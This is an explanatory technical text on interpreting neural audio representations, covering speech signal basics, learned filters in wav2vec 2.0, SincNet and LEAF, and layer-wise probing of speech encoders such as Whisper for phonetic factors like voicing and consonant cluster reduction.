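# Interpreting audio representations: probes, learned filters and generated sound

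## What audio representations are and what it means to interpret them

An audio representation is the set of numbers that a neural network computes from a sound on the way to its output. A speech recogniser, for example, computes millions of intermediate values as it turns a recording into text. These values are a by-product of training, and no engineer assigned them meanings. Interpreting a representation means working out which properties of the sound the values encode and naming those properties. Properties that vary from one sound to another, such as pitch, speaker, accent and instrument, are called factors, and a representation may keep or lose them.

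### Sound as a signal

Sound is a rapid change in air pressure. A waveform records that pressure over time, and a computer stores it as a list of measurements, or samples, taken at a fixed sampling rate. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for its high part and one for its low part, so a recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. The telephone network passes only frequencies below 4,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), so 8,000 samples a second are enough for phone calls (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Much of the hiss that separates "s" from "f" lies above 4,000 Hz, which is why callers spell their names out. Most speech models take 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), which keeps frequencies up to 8,000 Hz.

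Any complex wave is a sum of simple sine waves of different frequencies. A spectrum gives the strength of each frequency within one short stretch of sound. A spectrogram places many spectra side by side, with time running across, frequency running up and darker shades marking stronger frequencies. The rising note of a slide whistle appears as a rising line, and a hand clap as a vertical stripe. The usual method is to compute the spectrum of a 25-millisecond (ms) window, move the window forward by 10 ms and repeat.

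Equal steps in hertz do not sound equal. The mel scale corrects for this by spacing frequencies roughly as listeners hear them:

m = 1127 × ln(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz and m the result in mels. Going from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, and a listener hears a full octave. Going from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers about 24 mels, and the listener hears a rise of less than half a semitone. A log-mel spectrogram applies the same idea to whole spectra: it adds up the energy in, typically, 80 bands, narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, and takes the logarithm of each sum.

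### Speech sounds

When a person says "ah", air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx open and close at a regular rate. That rate is the fundamental frequency, or F0, and listeners hear it as pitch. F0 rises at the end of the question "Three o'clock?" It is easy to measure by eye on a plot of the sound wave. Jurafsky and Martin count ten repetitions of the wave in 38.75 ms of one woman's vowel, which gives an F0 of 258 Hz.

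Voicing is the vibration of the vocal folds during a speech sound. When a speaker turns a long [s] into a [z], the tongue stays in place and a buzz starts in the throat. The same difference separates "pat" from "bat" and "ten" from "den".

When the vocal folds vibrate at 115 Hz, they also produce harmonics at 230 Hz, 345 Hz and so on. The throat and mouth amplify some of these frequencies and damp others, depending on their shape. The amplified bands are called formants and are numbered from the lowest up. Jurafsky and Martin show the first two formants at 268 and 2,416 Hz for the vowel of "tea", and at 295 and 817 Hz for the vowel of "moo". If someone sings "tea" and then "moo" on one note, F0 stays fixed while the second formant drops by about 1,600 Hz, so the listener hears the same pitch with a different vowel. Formants also differ between speakers, and the higher ones depend more on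 the speaker's anatomy than on the vowel. A single measurement can therefore reflect both the vowel and the speaker, and this kind of mixing is a large part of why representations are hard to interpret.

A phone is a single speech sound, as opposed to a letter. The letter "c" represents the phone [s] in "cell" and [k] in "cougar". Music has no phones, but like speech it has pitch and harmonics. A violin and a clarinet playing the same note have the same fundamental frequency but differ, among other things, in the strength of each harmonic.

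### The models

A self-supervised speech model learns from recordings without transcripts or labels for phones or speakers. Researchers hide parts of the sound and train the network to fill them in. In wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced, a block of convolutional layers slides short learned filters along the raw waveform. The filters in the first layer are ten samples wide, short enough to plot. A Transformer, a type of network in which each time step can draw on all the others, then processes the result. Training hides about half of the time steps, and for each hidden step the network has to pick the true content from among 100 wrong candidates taken from the same utterance. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, kept this architecture but changed the training task. They first sort short stretches of speech into clusters of similar sound, then train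 the network to predict the cluster number of each hidden stretch. WavLM is a later model of the same family.

Whisper, by contrast, learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Its encoder turns a log-mel spectrogram into a representation, and its decoder generates text from that representation. The decoder can also identify the language, translate into English, or mark a segment as containing no speech.

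Audio classifiers assign a recording one or more labels, such as "siren" or "violin", from a fixed list. *CLAP* (2022) replaces the list with free text. It trains one encoder for audio and one for captions, so that a recording and its caption end up close together in a shared space and mismatched pairs end up far apart. A user can then compare a sound with any sentence. According to *Zero-Shot Audio Captioning Using Soft and Hard Prompts* (2024), the audio encoder often starts out as a classifier.

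A neural codec compresses sound and restores it. EnCodec, which *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022) describes, consists of an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder. The encoder produces 75 vectors for each second of 24 kHz audio. *EnCodecMAE* (2023) explains that the quantiser replaces each vector with an entry from a table of 1,024 learned vectors, then does the same to the remaining error, using up to 32 tables in turn. Each choice takes 10 bits, so all 32 tables together take 75 × 32 × 10 = 24,000 bits a second, a sixteenth of what the same audio takes up as 16-bit samples. A codec needs to keep the information whose loss a listener would notice, but it doesn't particularly need to separate that information into phones or speakers.

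Some generators produce a waveform without an input recording, from a short list of numbers called latent variables, which are usually drawn at random. In some designs, training also forces chosen variables to carry information that a second network can recover from the sound. A conditional generator takes an input that describes the sound to be made. The most common kind is the vocoder, which turns frame-by-frame features into a waveform.

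### Layers, frames and pooling

A network is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer below, so a model has a different representation of a sound at each layer. A factor may be easy to find in layer 6 and gone by layer 12. The smaller versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have 12 Transformer layers with vectors of 768 numbers, and the large versions have 24 layers with vectors of 1,024.

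Each layer outputs a sequence of frames, one vector per time step. In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the convolutional block sets the length of the step. Its seven layers have strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to 320 samples. At 16,000 samples a second, this gives one frame every 20 ms, or 50 a second. A one-second clip produces 49 frames, because each frame needs 400 samples (25 ms) of input and a 50th would run past the end. Whisper's frames are also 20 ms apart. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) describes Whisper's 30-second input as a grid of 3,000 spectrogram frames by 80 bands. A convolutional layer with a stride of two halves this to 1,500 frames. EnCodec also has 320 samples per frame, but it runs at 24 kHz, so its frames are 13.3 ms apart.

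In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the representation contains more numbers than the audio has samples. Three seconds of speech are 48,000 samples, which one layer of the smaller HuBERT represents as 149 frames of 768 numbers each, more than 114,000 in total. In the layers after the convolutional block, each frame can contain information from the whole utterance rather than just its own 20 ms, so a frame in the middle of a vowel may also encode the consonant before it.

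Phones and recordings last longer than frames, so researchers usually pool the frame vectors to get one vector for each phone or recording. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, average all the frames of a phone, so that an 80 ms consonant becomes the mean of about four vectors. For a question about whole recordings, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, instead keep the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the clip. A 100 ms laugh in a ten-second recording fills 5 of 500 frames, so averaging reduces its signal to a hundredth of its strength, while taking the maximum preserves it in full. Both methods discard the order of the frames.

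### Four claims about a factor

"The model encodes voicing" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different test. In every test, the model under study is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change.

| Claim | It holds when | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples, predicts the factor from the representation | the model and the probe |
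| Recoverable | a generator restores that property of the source from the representation | the model and the generator |
| Manipulable | a chosen change to the representation changes the factor in the generated sound as predicted | the model, the edit and the generator |
| Used | changing the factor inside the model changes the model's own output | the model and the edit |

Suppose a researcher collects a few thousand consonants, averages one layer's frames for each, and trains a probe to tell voiced consonants from voiceless ones. If the probe does well on speakers who were not in its training data, voicing is decodable at that layer. Voicing is also decodable from the raw waveform, where the vibration of the vocal folds appears as regular peaks, so the probe's success shows only that the information is still present at that layer, not whether later layers use it.

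The researcher now trains a vocoder on the same frames and checks whether each [b] in the source comes out as a [b]. It may not, even where the probe did well, because a vocoder is trained to sound right overall and can miss a faint cue that a probe detects. Conversely, a large generator may decode a pattern that is too intricate for a small probe. A generator can also fill in missing information from patterns in its training data. English has "spin" but no "sbin", so a vocoder trained on English could produce the correct voiceless consonant after an initial [s] even if the representation had lost that consonant's voicing.

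To test whether voicing can be manipulated, Choi and colleagues subtract the average representation of voiceless consonants from that of voiced ones and treat the difference as a voicing vector, **v**. They then replace each frame **R** of the target consonant with **R** + λ**v** and use a vocoder to turn the edited frames into sound. As λ grows, a [p] should drift towards [b], but neither of the earlier results guarantees this. The model may store voicing differently before different vowels, in which case no single vector would shift it in every context. Or the edit may push the frames to values that no real speech produces, and the vocoder, which has never received such input, may produce noise.

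Even a perfect [b] would not show that the speech model uses voicing. Choi and colleagues make their edit at WavLM's final layer, so no part of WavLM runs after it. They then produce the sound with a vocoder, a separate network they trained to turn WavLM frames back into audio. The sound is evidence of how the representation encodes voicing and how the vocoder responds to it, but WavLM could make its own predictions without using voicing and the audio would sound the same.

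Testing the last claim requires editing the middle of the model and running the rest of the same model on the result. With Whisper, one could alter the frames of the [p] in "pat" halfway up the encoder and check whether the transcript changes to "bat". Aparin and colleagues intervene on Whisper in this way, but they target false detections of speech. They shift the encoder's activations and measure Whisper's own estimate of the probability that a clip contains no speech. HuBERT produces no transcript, so the output to check would be its predicted cluster numbers.

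This test can give a negative result even when the other three succeed. In "a pat of butter", the surrounding words may determine the transcript, in which case the edit would change nothing even though voicing is decodable, recoverable and manipulable at that layer. A positive result does not depend on the other three either. A researcher can copy in the activations from a recording of "bat" without a probe or a vocoder. If the transcript changes, Whisper uses the difference between the two consonants, even if a simple probe failed to find it and no vocoder could make it audible.

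### Discovering a factor and naming it

A probe can only look for what its labels describe. In the voicing example, phoneticians had labelled the consonants before anybody trained a probe. Discovery methods first find a regularity in the representation, and a person or another model then has to work out what it corresponds to. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with how strongly it is active, is a sparse feature, which initially has no name. Aparin and colleagues name features in several ways, such as searching for features whose activity matches an existing label, averaging the spectrograms of the frames where a feature is active, or running those frames through a captioning model and having a language model condense the captions.

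The two steps can fail separately. Suppose a feature is active on vowels and on [b], [d] and [z], but inactive on [p], [t] and [s]. Both "voicing" and "low-frequency energy" would fit these recordings, because voiced sounds tend to have more energy at low frequencies than voiceless ones. More speech of the same kind may never show which name is right, but distant thunder would, because it is low and has no regular vibration. If the feature responds to thunder, the regularity is still real, but "voicing" is the wrong name for it.

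## Looking at learned filters

In a network that takes in raw audio, only the first layer's weights are easy to read. Each filter in that layer is a row of weights that lines up with consecutive samples of the sound. The network multiplies each weight by the sample under it, adds up the products, slides the filter along and repeats. The sum is large when the sound rises and falls in step with the weights, so a filter whose weights trace a wave picks out sound near that wave's frequency.

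### Reading one filter

The Fourier transform of the weights gives the filter's frequency response, a curve showing its gain, the factor by which it multiplies a sine wave of each frequency. A researcher reads the peak frequency and the 3 dB cutoffs from this curve. The cutoffs are the frequencies on either side of the peak where the output has half its peak power. Decibels (dB) express power ratios on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of two is about 3 dB and a factor of ten is 10 dB. The range between the cutoffs is the passband, and a filter with one clear passband is a band-pass filter.

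The first-layer filters of wav2vec 2.0 are ten samples wide, which at 16 kHz is 0.625 ms. Suppose one of them holds a 2 kHz cosine. A cycle takes eight samples, so the weights h[0] to h[9] are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1 and 0.71. The gain at frequency f is

G(f) = | Σ h[n] × e^(−2πi × f × n / 16000) |, summed over n = 0 to 9

At 2,000 Hz the gain is about 5.52. At 0 Hz every exponential equals 1, so the gain is the sum of the weights, 1.71. The difference is only 10 dB, so a filter shaped like a pure 2 kHz tone still passes a tenth as much power at 0 Hz as at 2,000 Hz. Its passband runs from about 1,350 to 2,650 Hz, a width of 1,300 Hz. In an 80-band mel spectrogram, neighbouring bands in that region are about 84 Hz apart. Short filters select frequency coarsely however they are trained, whereas a 401-sample filter holding the same cosine would have a passband of roughly 35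 Hz.

The filters in a layer are in arbitrary order, so researchers sort them by peak frequency and plot their responses side by side. The peaks then form a rising line. Sorting guarantees the rise, so only the shape of the line is informative. Filters spaced evenly in hertz give a straight line. Mel filters give a curve that starts shallow and steepens, because more of them are at low frequencies. A mel filter bank reaching up to 8 kHz has about 35% of its filters below 1 kHz, compared with 12.5% for even spacing. Gammatone filters, which imitate the frequency analysis of the inner ear, give a similar curve.

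The plot doesn't show timing. Li, Qian and Wang (2015), in *Automatic Instrument Recognition in Polyphonic Music Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that many of their learned filters were shifted copies of one another. A filter gives its largest output when the wave lines up with its weights, so a network needs copies at several offsets to detect a wave that can start at any moment. The copies have the same frequency response, so they look like duplicates on the plot even though they respond at different times.

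### Filters learned from transcribed speech

The layers that replace a spectrogram are called the front end. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (Vieting, Schlüter and Ney, 2023) compares the filters of several front ends in speech recognisers trained on 960 hours of read English. One front end had 150 first-layer filters, each 160 samples (10 ms) long. Most became band-pass filters resembling a gammatone bank, closely spaced at low frequencies and wider at high frequencies. Some had no clear passband.

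The filters in the convolutional block of wav2vec 2.0, trained on the same task, had wider passbands that were more evenly spaced in hertz, and they suppressed other frequencies only weakly. Several had more than one passband. About 14% of the filters peaked at 0 Hz and another 10% at 8 kHz, the two ends of the range. A filter that peaks at 0 Hz has weights mostly of one sign and roughly averages neighbouring samples, while one that peaks at 8 kHz has weights that alternate in sign and responds to differences between adjacent samples. Much of this is probably because the filters are only ten samples long, which is too short to separate narrow bands below 1 kHz. The filters of a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on unlabelled speech looked very similar.

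The untidy filters in the wav2vec 2.0 block worked about as well as the gammatone-like ones. On the harder of the two test sets, the recogniser got 7.5% of words wrong with the wav2vec 2.0 block, 7.6% with the gammatone-like filters and 7.2% with an ordinary log-mel spectrogram.

The filters in both front ends came out in no particular order. In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) put a bank of randomly initialised filters, each 256 samples long, in front of six layers of two-dimensional convolutions, which treat the filter outputs like an image with time along one side and filter number along the other. The filters again became band-pass and gammatone-like, but neighbouring filters formed groups whose centre frequencies rose or fell step by step.

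The layers above probably cause this grouping. Each of their kernels covers three time steps and three neighbouring channels, so it can directly combine two frequency bands only if their channels are close together. In wav2vec 2.0, by contrast, every filter in the second layer draws on all the channels of the first, so their order doesn't matter. The grouping therefore reflects the architecture as much as it reflects speech. With the same design, shortening the filters from 400 samples made little difference until they reached 16, when training failed to converge.

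### Past the first layer

The frequency response of a first-layer filter predicts its output for any sound, because the filter only multiplies and adds. Its response to two tones played together is the sum of its responses to each. This stops being true after the first activation function, the non-linear step that follows a layer. Filters higher up also work on the outputs of other filters, so the Fourier transform of their weights no longer shows which sounds they respond to. Researchers instead treat the front end as a black box and play sounds into it.

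Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, fed one-second sine waves from 10 Hz to 8 kHz, in steps of 10 Hz, through the whole convolutional block of wav2vec 2.0. For each tone they averaged the output frames into one vector. They then measured the cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two vectors) from each tone to the next, and added up the distances to make a frequency scale. Unlike on the mel scale, a step of 10 Hz was about as long at the top of the range as at the bottom.

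Vieting and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 and found that the centre frequencies of the output channels followed a straight line less closely than Choi and Yeo's result had suggested. But the two tests measured different things. The distance between output vectors combines all the channels, whereas a centre frequency describes a single channel, so the channels could cluster at some frequencies while the total distance per step stayed roughly constant.

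Sine waves can also stand in for more complicated sounds. Choi and Yeo added three of them together, one for the fundamental frequency and one each for the first and second formants. They drew the resulting vectors as a two-dimensional map, in which the formant values formed a separate grid for each fundamental frequency. In another test they placed a short 800 Hz burst inside a 200 Hz tone. The frames changed even for a burst of 10 ms, though less distinctly than for longer ones. Such tests let the experimenter control everything in the sound. But three pure tones are a poor approximation of a vowel, since a real formant boosts a whole band of harmonics, and a non-linear network may respond differently to a real vowel.

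Gradient ascent uses the network's own weights to construct a test sound. Lee, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms*, needed it because SampleCNN's filters were only three samples long. They started from 729 samples of random noise, about 33 ms, and chose one filter. They computed how a small change to each sample would alter that filter's activation, added the normalised changes to the noise, and repeated the step several times. The resulting waveform strongly activated the chosen filter but still looked noisy, so they plotted its spectrum and sorted the filters by peak frequency, as one does for first-layer filters.

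In the first layer, the spectra fell into three bands, which is about as many as a three-sample filter allows. In higher layers, the sorted peaks bent more and more towards a curve like the mel scale. In a follow-up, *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2017) trained the same type of network on music, spoken commands, and traffic and warning sounds, all at 16 kHz. The curve bent in each case, but the traffic network had simpler filters concentrated at low frequencies, and the music network had more low-frequency filters than the speech network. The spacing therefore depends on the training sounds as well as the architecture.

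Gradient ascent finds one sound that excites a unit but doesn't reveal the other sounds that do. If a unit responds equally to a 300 Hz hum and a 3 kHz whistle, the procedure may produce either one or a mixture, depending on the starting noise. The result may also be unlike any recorded sound. Researchers have adapted the method to reconstruct sound by matching the output of a whole layer. For generators, they average a layer's feature maps instead.

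### Filters that are readable by design

Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet*, took a different route to readable filters and built a first layer that can hold nothing else. An ordinary network learns every weight of a filter. SincNet learns two numbers, the lower cutoff f₁ and the upper cutoff f₂, and computes the weights from them:

g[n] = 2f₂ × sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ × sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

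Each of the two terms is a low-pass filter, which lets through everything below its cutoff. Subtracting one from the other leaves the band between f₁ and f₂. A perfect band-pass filter would need infinitely many weights, so SincNet cuts the filter off at a fixed length and fades out the ends to reduce the error this causes. SincNet learns only the two cutoffs of each filter, so 80 filters of 100 samples have 160 learned parameters, compared with 8,000 in an ordinary layer.

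The restriction helped most where data was scarce. With 12 to 15 seconds of training speech per speaker, SincNet misidentified 0.85% of test sentences among the 462 speakers in the TIMIT corpus, compared with 1.65% for an ordinary network on raw audio. Among 2,484 speakers from LibriSpeech, the error rates were closer, at 0.96% for SincNet and 1.00% for the ordinary network.

To see what the speaker network had learned, Ravanelli and Bengio added up the frequency responses of all its filters. The total had three peaks: one in the range of voice pitch, one near 500 Hz, where first formants lie on average, and one between 900 and 1,400 Hz, where some second formants lie. They concluded that the filters had adapted to speaker identification. The ordinary network also favoured low frequencies but showed no clear formant peaks.

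This is weaker evidence than it looks. A SincNet with random cutoffs has band-pass filters before any training, so their band-pass shape isn't a finding. Training can change only the filters' cutoffs, and where those end up depends partly on where they started. Ravanelli and Bengio describe starting the cutoffs either at random or on the mel scale, and the mel scale already puts most filters at low frequencies. They also named the peaks afterwards, by comparing them with known averages for pitch and formants, which cover much of the range below 1,400 Hz anyway. Finally, the sum counts every filter equally. In SincNet, later layers set how much each filter contributes, so a tall peak could come from filters that have little effect on the network's output.

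Another of their experiments is more convincing because the correct result was known in advance. They added strong noise to TIMIT between 2.0 and 2.5 kHz and trained both networks to recognise speech. Both networks developed a dip in their summed response at exactly that band. In SincNet the dip was visible after one hour of speech, when the ordinary network had only begun to favour low frequencies. In this case the position of the filters does reflect something in the data, and SincNet made it easier to see early on.

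### Do networks discover an auditory scale?

Several early studies reported that networks trained on raw audio learn the frequency spacing of human hearing without being given it. Li and colleagues wrote that the first layer of their instrument recogniser "seems to learn an auditory scale filter bank". Qu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network from Raw Waveforms*, trained a network on city sounds such as drills and dog barks. Most of its filters had centre frequencies below 2.5 kHz, and the sorted centres lay close to an exponential curve. Abdoli, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *End-to-End Environmental Sound Classification using a 1D Convolutional Neural Network*, played sine waves into the first layer of a similar classifier, found that its filters were spaced roughly logarithmically, and compared this spacing to that of human hearing.

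The same study also gives reason to doubt that the network learned an auditory filter bank. Abdoli and colleagues found that many individual first-layer filters were noisy and had no dominant frequency. When they replaced the layer with fixed gammatone filters, accuracy rose from 85% to 89%. If the layer had already learned an auditory filter bank, this change should have helped little. However, the gammatone layer also had four times as many filters, each eight times as long, which could also explain the gain.

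Learnable front ends allow a better test, because their filters have a known starting point. *LEAF* (2021) introduced the front end that most of these tests use, and describes it as controlled by just a few hundred parameters. Each filter is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope, with a learned centre frequency and bandwidth. LEAF then smooths the energy in each band and applies per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which divides a band's energy by a running average of its recent level, so that steady noise shrinks and sudden changes stand out. The filters usually start on the mel scale. If they are still there after training, the mel scale may suit the task, or training may never have moved them.

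Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, separated these explanations by starting LEAF's 40 filters in four arrangements: on the mel scale, on the similar Bark scale, evenly spaced in hertz, and at random. They trained each version to detect speech in noise and to identify 397 bird species. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between each filter's frequency response before and after training, which is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

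| Starting filters | Speech detection: mean distance moved | Speech detection: F1 score | Bird species: mean distance moved | Bird species: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

In speech detection, the evenly spaced filters moved least and scored slightly higher than the mel filters. If the mel scale were the best arrangement for speech, they should have drifted towards it. The random filters had the most to gain from moving, yet they stayed close to their poor starting arrangement and scored worst. The distances for birds are larger, partly because a small shift adds a lot to the distance when a filter is narrow, but the overall arrangement changed visibly only for the random start, which became more evenly spaced. Anderson and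 colleagues conclude that training gets stuck near its starting point. Mel-like filters in a plot from such a front end therefore mostly reflect how it was initialised.

Meng, Sethu and Ambikairajah (2024), in *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?*, found the same lack of filter movement in keyword spotting, emotion recognition and language identification. Only the PCEN stage changed noticeably. They suggest that the initial mel filters may already be optimal, but they tried no other initialization, and Anderson and colleagues' results with evenly spaced filters are evidence against this. Training also made little difference to accuracy in keyword spotting, which was 94.8% with LEAF frozen at its initial values and 95.2% with everything trained. In language identification, however, training the filters but not PCEN gave 95.1%, against 91.7% for the frozen version, a surprisingly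 large gain if the filters barely changed. With three runs per setting, it is hard to conclude more.

The training task can affect how far learned filters move from their starting values. Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, trained LEAF and SincNet front ends on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips. When the network had to predict the labels, the filters stayed near their starting scale. When it had to identify which segments came from the same clip, without using labels, LEAF's filters moved much further, away from the mel scale and towards nearly even spacing. In a later test on spoken commands, LEAF reached 76.1% accuracy from a random start and 75.0% from a mel start, a difference well within the variation between runs. Freezing PCEN lowered the mel-start result much more, to 57.4%.

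The best evidence for the original claim comes from filters with no imposed shape. In the 2025 speech recogniser of Vieting and colleagues, randomly initialised filters became something like a gammatone bank, though nothing in the front end's design required it. Networks can therefore learn an auditory spacing when long, unconstrained filters are trained on transcribed speech. They don't do so in general, since wav2vec 2.0's short filters and the label-free LEAF both ended up closer to even spacing. The resemblance also need not reflect anything about hearing, because pitch and the lower formants lie at the low end of the spectrum, and any system that has to tell vowels apart has reason to resolve those frequencies finely.

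### What later layers do with a filter's output

A filter's frequency response shows which frequencies it lets through, but not how later layers use its output. For example, when the 2 kHz filter from the worked example receives a woman's vowel with a fundamental frequency of 258 Hz, five harmonics of the voice fall inside its passband. They reinforce each other once per cycle of the vocal folds, so the filter's output swells and fades 258 times a second. The first layer of wav2vec 2.0 produces 3,200 values a second, easily enough to capture this variation. A later layer could therefore read the pitch of the voice from a filter centred at almost eight times that frequency, and the label "2 kHz detector" would leave out this function.

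Later layers can also build sharp filters out of blunt ones. SincNet makes a band-pass filter by subtracting one low-pass filter from another, and an ordinary second layer can do much the same with a weight of +1 on one channel and −1 on another. Later layers can lengthen filters too. In wav2vec 2.0, a second-layer filter covers 20 samples of sound and a seventh-layer filter covers 400, so the block as a whole can separate frequencies that no single first-layer filter could. If a later layer gives a channel a weight near zero, that channel's filter has almost no effect, however well shaped it is.

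Removing a filter shows whether the network depends on it. In 2023, Vieting and colleagues ranked the 150 long filters of their gammatone-like front end by how sharply each response peaked, then set some of them to zero in the trained recogniser and counted word errors. Removing the 20 least selective filters changed the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while removing just five of the most selective ones made it clearly worse. So in this recogniser, the filters with no clear passband were mostly by-products of imperfect training, though removing 50 of the least selective did raise the error rate from 7.0% to 7.7%. The team didn't repeat the test on wav2vec 2.0, so it remains open whether the quarter of its filters that peak at 0 Hz or 8 kHz are also by-products or whether later layers use their output.

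## Probing classifiers: predicting known properties from a layer

A probe is a small model trained to test whether a factor can be decoded from a network layer. Researchers can apply probes to any layer, using ordinary recordings labelled for that factor.

### The procedure

The researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled recordings through it and saves the frames of every layer. Each label then needs a time in the recording. For phones, this usually comes from forced alignment, in which a program uses a recording and its transcript to work out when each phone starts and ends. *S-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a self-supervised speech model, labels each frame with the phone at the frame's centre. A frame that spans two phones therefore gets only one label. Other studies pool the frames of each phone first.

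The simplest common probe is logistic regression. With two classes, such as voiced and voiceless, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + b))

Here **h** is the frame or pooled vector, **w** holds one learned weight for each number in **h**, b is a learned offset, and p is the probability of "voiced". If **w** · **h** + b comes to 0, p is 0.5. At 2 it is 0.88, and at −2 it is 0.12. Training adjusts **w** and b to raise the probability of the correct labels. With more than two classes, each class k has its own weights and offset, and the probabilities add up to 1:

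p(k) = exp(**w**ₖ · **h** + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ · **h** + bⱼ)

For two classes and a vector of 768 numbers, a linear probe has 769 learned values. A small non-linear probe adds a hidden layer between the vector and the output, and with 200 hidden units it has about 154,000 learned values. It can find patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as a number that is high for voiced sounds after a vowel but low for voiced sounds after a pause. It can also memorise its training examples more easily.

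Each layer gets its own probe, so a 12-layer encoder gives 12 scores. Plotted against depth, they form a layer profile.

The test recordings should come from speakers who are absent from the training data. Suppose the task is to detect whether a speaker has dropped the last consonant of a word, and one woman in the corpus nearly always drops it. If she appears in both the training and test data, a probe can predict "dropped" from her voice alone.

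### A worked example: dropped consonants

Many English speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes". Linguists call this consonant cluster reduction. It is widespread in African American English, and commercial speech recognisers make more errors with speakers of that dialect than with other speakers. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines how the two encoders represent this reduction.

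Their recordings came from 156 speakers in Washington, DC and Detroit. To label the clusters, they gave a forced aligner two pronunciations of each word, one with the final consonant and one without, and used whichever fit the audio better. The labels therefore come from an acoustic model, and its errors limit how well any probe can score. From more than 85,000 candidates they kept 6,760 tokens (individual occurrences of a word), 3,409 with the full cluster and 3,351 reduced. They capped each word at 400 tokens so that "and" and "just" would not dominate. Even so, /st/, /nd/ and /nt/ account for 6,244 of the tokens, and four rarer clusters make up the remaining 516.

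Mojarad and Tang ran each full utterance through the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and through the encoder of Whisper-small. Both have 12 Transformer layers with vectors of 768 numbers. For each token, they averaged the frames of the cluster, or of the one remaining consonant if the token was reduced. This gave 12 tables of 6,760 × 768 numbers for each model. At one point they call their probes linear, but the probes had a hidden layer of 200 units. They divided the data into four parts, with no speaker in more than one, and tested on each part in turn.

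The first task was to tell reduced clusters from full ones, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was typically between 70% and 80% for both models. In wav2vec 2.0 it peaked at layer 5, rose again around layer 9 and fell after layer 10. In Whisper it rose through the lower layers and then levelled off. Scores for the rare clusters are much less reliable. The /mp/ probes had 90 tokens in all, and one of their test sets had only 11, so misclassifying one more token would lower accuracy on that set by about nine percentage points.

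A full cluster contains a stop consonant such as [t] and a reduced one does not, so the spans given to the probe always differ. Mojarad and Tang therefore also trained probes on the first consonant alone, using its first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Accuracy was still high and rose as the portion grew. They attribute this to coarticulation, the way a speaker's mouth prepares for the next sound during the current one. However, the encoder can carry information about the [t] from later frames back into the frames of the [s], which could also explain the result. Cutting the recording off after the [s] before encoding it would distinguish between the two explanations.

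The second task was to identify the missing consonant. "Want" and "wand" can both lose their last sound and end in [n]. Mojarad and Tang trained the probe to tell /nt/ words from /nd/ words using only the [n] of reduced tokens, then tested it on full clusters from other speakers. At layer 9 it reached about 93.5% with wav2vec 2.0 and 95% with Whisper. They conclude that the encoders represent a reduced cluster as a systematic variant of the full one and preserve cues to the dropped consonant.

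The cluster's identity is clearly decodable from the frames of the [n], but the source of that information is less clear. Some of it may be in the sound, since English speakers tend to shorten an [n] before [t]. But a frame at layer 9 can also carry information about the whole word, and a probe that had learned to recognise "and" would classify its cluster as /nd/ correctly for any speaker. Mojarad and Tang limited each word to 100 tokens in this task, but they do not describe using different words for training and testing. Accuracy fell to between 46% and 53% when they shuffled the labels, but it would also fall this way if the probe had learned words. Testing the probe on words outside the training data would be more informative.

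### From speech recognisers to canonical correlation

Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used the same procedure on DeepSpeech2, a recogniser that turns spectrograms into letters. DeepSpeech2 was trained without phone labels, and English spelling is a poor guide to phones. They took frames from its two convolutional and seven recurrent layers (layers that process the frames in sequence) and trained probes to assign each frame one of 60 phone labels. Always guessing the most common phone would have been right 7.25% of the time.

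The first convolutional layer gave better accuracy than the spectrogram, but the second gave much worse. Accuracy then rose to 33.7% at the fifth recurrent layer before falling again. Part of the drop at the second layer comes from timing, because each convolutional layer halves the number of frames. After two of them, the frames are 40 ms apart, many straddle two phones, and the probe has a quarter as many training examples. When Belinkov and Glass ran the same trained layers without skipping frames, accuracy changed more smoothly across layers but still dropped at the second.

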